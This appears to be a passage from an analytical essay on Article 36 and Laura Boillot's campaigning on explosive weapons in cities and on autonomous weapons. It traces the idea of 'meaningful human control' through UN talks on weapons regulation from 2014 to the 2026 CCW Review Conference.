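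The figures for injuries are much weaker, because the project estimates them from deaths. In its earlier data, the injured made up between 41 and 79 percent of monthly civilian casualties, so it multiplies deaths by about 0.7 for a minimum and 3.8 for a maximum. For 22,600 deaths, this gives a range of about 15,700 to 85,000 people injured. Even the maximum may be too low where recording is good. In Ukraine, the United Nations (2026) reported more than 2,500 civilians killed and 12,000 injured in 2025, or nearly five injured for each death. That count is not limited to explosive weapons.

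Action on Armed Violence keeps a separate count from English-language media. A reposted summary of its report, AOAV (2026), gives 45,362 civilians killed or injured in 2025, 97 percent of them in populated areas. That is more than double the rate in INEW's figure for 2019, which also came from English-language media. The increase is weak evidence about whether the declaration works, because much of the harm comes from states that have not endorsed it. The Explosive Weapons Monitor attributes 56 percent of the deaths in 2025 to the armed forces of Israel, which has not endorsed the declaration.

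In March 2026, INEW's *News* page carried a warning of escalating harm in Iran and across the Middle East.

The endorsing states' own record is a better test of the declaration. The Monitor linked civilian harm in 2025 to the forces of eight of them (Cambodia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Somalia, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States), up from five in 2024. An incident does not by itself breach the declaration, which leaves states free to use explosive weapons in cities when they judge it appropriate. INEW had tried to narrow that freedom in 2019.

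## Autonomous weapons: what the speeches and UN statements show

Boillot most likely began working on autonomous weapons because her employer, Article 36, did. This is an inference from the dates, since she does not seem to have published her own account. Article 36 helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched in 2013, the year after Boillot reportedly joined Article 36. In May 2014 she spoke for Article 36 at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons.

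Governments had taken up the subject quickly. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, counted 44 states that spoke about it publicly for the first time in 2013. That November, CCW members agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting. Some 86 governments attended, and the campaign sent 40 people.

### The argument of May 2014

Boillot spoke on the first day, 13 May. The full text is in Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014). She began with existing practice, saying that people expect humans to control when, where and how they use weapons, and to control the effects. She said that existing law on the use of force implies this, so deploying a weapon outside all human control would be legally and ethically unacceptable.

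Boillot worried that growing autonomy might erode the expectation. Governments broadly agreed that weapons must stay under "some sort of human control" but had not said what sort, so she asked them to write into law an explicit requirement of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". States would have a duty to ensure that control, which would in effect prohibit any weapon that operated without it. By starting from this duty, Article 36 also avoided having to define a technology that most delegations regarded as still in the future.

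The claim about existing law is the weakest part of the argument, because opponents can reply that existing law is enough, as the United Kingdom later did about explosive weapons. Russia says the same about autonomous weapons. In September 2026 its delegate told CCW members that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Boillot's reasoning suggests an answer, that armies can stretch an implied rule more easily than a written one, but this was a prediction, and in 2014 she offered no cases to support it.

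Boillot also asked governments to explain how they controlled the "automatic" and "semi-autonomous" weapons they already had, and how their national policies defined human control. The request was sensible because the answers would have helped define the new term using existing military practice.

Wareham reported that meaningful human control became the main common ground at the meeting, although the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate" levels of human judgment. Only five states called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Wareham coordinated the campaign and had an interest in reporting success, but the small number of states backing a ban makes the account more believable. Boillot's speech does not explain much of the agreement, because Article 36 had handed out a paper on autonomous weapons the previous November and Norway used the phrase "meaningful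 human control" in its own opening statement.

### April 2015: what weakens control

The CCW held a second meeting of experts from 13 to 17 April 2015. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) reproduces four statements. Boillot gave the first and the last, and Thomas Nash gave one on the laws of war. The page does not name the speaker of the other statement, which consists of short remarks on the characteristics of autonomous weapons.

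On 13 April Boillot pointed out that no delegation had argued for weapons without human control. She wanted the CCW to agree on that principle first, to avoid complicated debates about hypothetical machines. She also said that the law is addressed to humans. A machine can calculate but cannot make a legal judgement, so people have to apply the rules to each attack in its particular circumstances.

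The meaning of "attack" is therefore important, and Boillot warned that autonomy could broaden it. If an army could count a week of strikes across a whole province as one attack, a commander could approve the launch and claim to have controlled everything that followed.

Two days later Nash explained what weakens control. An attack must have limits in time and space, he said, and the user has less control over the effects of a weapon if it:

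- operates for longer
- operates over a wider area
- uses broader "proxy indicators", the signs by which it recognises a target
- operates where more people and objects match those signs.

An invented example shows how these factors work. A commander sends an armed drone to find and destroy tanks, which it recognises by their shape and engine heat. Scouts have just seen three tanks and nobody else in one square kilometre of desert, and the drone will search only there, for ten minutes. The commander has a good idea of what it will hit. If the search lasts twelve hours instead, the tanks may leave and a convoy of refugees may arrive. If it covers 200 square kilometres, the scouts won't have seen most of the area. If the drone looks only for large, hot engines, buses and tractors will match. If the search is near a town, there will be many more buses. Each of these changes leaves the commander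 knowing less about who might die, even though the order is the same.

Nash did not say how long is too long or how wide is too wide, but he argued that states could not leave these questions to their own lawyers. He said that few states comply with the legal review article, and that their reviews lack transparency and follow no common standard. On 17 April, Boillot argued that the CCW should discuss legal reviews of all weapons, not only autonomous ones.

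Some participants had recommended a "legal pause" that would let development go ahead before states made new rules. Nash replied that states often defend weapons they already have by saying nobody has prohibited them. In her closing statement, Boillot asked for a series of international meetings dedicated to prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and named the UN Human Rights Council as another possible forum.

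### Objections to "meaningful human control"

Some states thought the term too vague. On both days, Boillot gave much the same answer, that governments that found it vague should push for focused work on what it means. This was a good way to keep the discussion going, but it did not define the term. It also let her make too much of the fact that nobody had spoken against human control, since states can agree on the phrase while disagreeing on nearly everything it requires. Russia, for example, also called human control important in September 2026, but said each state should decide what form it takes.

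Article 36 had a better answer in *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General that broke control down into three duties. Users must sufficiently understand the system, including what will trigger it to use force. They must also sufficiently evaluate the place where they will use it, and limit how long and over what area it operates enough to apply the existing legal rules meaningfully. "Sufficiently" still leaves room for argument, but the laws of war already depend on such terms, as in the ban on attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm. Article 36 reasonably proposed agreeing on general rules first and judging particular technologies against them later.

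A second objection is that people can exercise control through a weapon's autonomous functions. The United States told the 2014 meeting that weapons do not make decisions, and that humans set the criteria against which the machine matches what it detects. Boillot started from almost the same premise in 2015, saying that machines do not make legal judgements, but she drew a different conclusion. Article 36 held that a human had to be able to judge each attack, while the United States held that the human decision could lie in the criteria. They disagree about how far in advance, and how generally, a person can set the criteria and still be said to control the result. Nash's four factors are useful because they make this a question of degree.

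The unattributed remarks of 15 April 2015 put the burden of proof on a weapon's users, who should not develop or use it unless they could demonstrate meaningful human control. In 2024 Article 36 conceded part of the American argument by accepting that anti-missile systems such as Israel's Iron Dome can fire under meaningful human control, because operators understand what will trigger them and can limit where and for how long they run. The concession seems right, and it makes Article 36's position easier for armed forces to accept.

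In 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that well-designed robots might follow the law better than soldiers and save civilian lives. He thought they should not be deployed until they could comply with the law, but that a ban was premature. Article 36's main reply is the moral claim that letting a machine process people as targets is dehumanising. In its 2024 submission, Article 36 adds that such systems might fail to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and might be biased by race, age or gender. These practical risks are a better answer to Arkin than the moral claim alone, but advances in technology could reduce them. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths could still favour the robots if they proved more accurate.

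### Lessons from cluster bombs

On 28 April 2015, eleven days after the Geneva meeting ended, Boillot spoke at the centenary conference of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. She discussed nuclear weapons, then explosive weapons, and finally autonomous weapons, as a possible future threat. She then drew lessons from the cluster bomb campaign that she thought other campaigns should use.

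Her first lesson was to show the harm to people, through survivors' stories and cautious figures that opponents could not easily discredit. This was hardly possible for autonomous weapons, since, as Boillot said in the same speech, "killer robots do not yet exist". Without survivors or casualty figures, campaigners relied on ethical arguments and forecasts. They could still succeed, since the CCW had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 before armies used them. Delegates often cited that precedent in 2014, although blinding lasers are a much narrower category than weapons that select their own targets.

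By 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* described the weapons as "already a reality". Documenting their victims will still be difficult. Investigators can identify an unexploded cluster bomb by looking at it, but the same armed drone may attack under an operator's control one day and on a computer's instructions the next. They would often need the military's records to tell which was used in an attack.

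Boillot's second lesson was to have one clear aim, such as "ban cluster bombs". "Ban killer robots" is just as short, but it is less clear what the ban would cover. In 2024 Article 36 recommended thinking of autonomous weapons as systems or processes, not as objects, which is more accurate but much harder to express as a short campaign aim.

She also recommended a broad membership. The CMC had active members in over 100 countries, while the campaign's delegation to the 2014 meeting came from a dozen member organisations in countries including Austria, Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States. The comparison is a little unfair because the campaign was only a year old, but it was still far from matching the CMC's breadth.

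Austria has pressed hard for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and many other governments support one. But no government appears to have opened treaty negotiations outside the CCW, as Norway did on cluster munitions.

The biggest difference from the cluster munitions campaign has been momentum. Boillot said that moving quickly can make the outcome seem inevitable. The Oslo Process took fifteen months from its first conference to a finished treaty. Talks on autonomous weapons were in their thirteenth year by late 2026. By then the weapons had spread, and if anything the delay had made them, rather than a ban, seem inevitable.

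### From the 2014 position to the 2024 proposal

| Issue | Boillot's statement, May 2014 | Article 36's proposal, May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Ensure meaningful human control over individual attacks | The same aim, with duties to understand the system, evaluate the setting and limit time and area |
| Prohibitions | Systems that operate without such control | Systems that cannot meet the duties, and all systems that target people directly |
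| Existing weapons | States should explain how they control them | Anti-missile systems stay lawful, subject to the duties |
| Forum | The CCW | A process open to all states that no single country can block |

The combination of a duty and a prohibition was there from the start. The 2024 version adds detail on what control involves, and its limits on time and area follow from Nash's 2015 statement. Its main addition is the ban on systems that target people. Article 36 compared this to the difference between mines that target people and mines that target vehicles. The ban gives campaigners a clearer demand than "meaningful human control" because it depends on what a weapon is meant to hit, not on how well its user understands it.

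Article 36 also broadened its definition of autonomous weapons. When Boillot said in 2015 that killer robots did not exist, she meant fully autonomous weapons. The 2024 definition includes anti-missile guns and interceptors, which armies had already been using for years. The broader definition helped Article 36 argue for regulating many systems and banning only some.

### Boillot, Moyes and Nash

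The wording of the 2015 statements is poor evidence of who developed these ideas, because Boillot's speech of 13 April and Nash's of 15 April share several sentences almost word for word, including the passage about machines and legal judgements. Either someone at Article 36 wrote that passage and both speakers used it, or the two of them drafted it together.

Article 36 credits Moyes with promoting the term, and he has the strongest claim to the central idea. Nash gave the most detailed public account of it in 2015. But Article 36 says that Boillot contributed to its "strategy" on autonomous weapons as well as its work, which suggests that she did more than read out statements. Her 2015 speech on campaigning is consistent with that.

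Other colleagues later spoke for the organisation at the expert talks. Maya Brehm delivered its statement in April 2018 (Minor 2018, *Drawing a line*), and Elizabeth Minor did so in August 2024 (Minor 2024, *No reason to delay negotiations*). Boillot now focuses on explosive weapons and helps manage the organisation. Her role in the autonomous weapons work was probably largest in the first years.

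Boillot returned to the subject on 14 November 2024, at the annual meeting of CCW members. The statement, published by Article 36 (2024), covers the whole agenda and discusses autonomous weapons near the end. Boillot said the technology was advancing while the talks failed to reach meaningful conclusions. She also said too many states that claimed to care about civilians let the opponents of any controls "set the terms of the debate".

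Earlier, in a passage on incendiary weapons, Boillot asked why anyone should trust the CCW to regulate new technology when its members would not discuss weapons it already covered. The CCW has a protocol on incendiary weapons, but its members had refused to put them on the agenda. Some of the states that prevented this discussion also insisted that the CCW was the only proper forum for autonomous weapons. In 2014 she had called the CCW meeting an important opportunity.

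### The talks in 2026

The CCW made some progress in 2026. On 4 September its group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, confirm that humanitarian law applies, and deal with risk and accountability. They also require "control and human judgment" and set out how people are to exercise it.

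That wording differs slightly from Article 36's. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that the text affirms "meaningful human control", but the chair's own description is probably a better guide to the text. According to the same report, campaigners criticised the text for stopping short of a ban on weapons designed to strike people, which Article 36 had called a "critical moral and societal priority". Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

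The elements did not specify whether the result would be a treaty. That question went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one.

The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November with an agreement to hold further talks and develop rules within two years. The agreement left open whether the rules would be legally binding (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Reuters). In a release, the Swiss foreign ministry called this a mandate to begin drafting an instrument (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that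 states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because states can now draft a text but have not promised to make it binding.

In April 2015 Boillot suggested that the 2016 Review Conference might agree a mandate to negotiate new rules. Ten years after that conference, states have agreed to develop rules, but any one of them can still block the result. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the current framework. Article 36 had already called for such a process in 2024. A treaty made that way could be stronger and finished sooner, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join it, as they have not joined the cluster munitions treaty.
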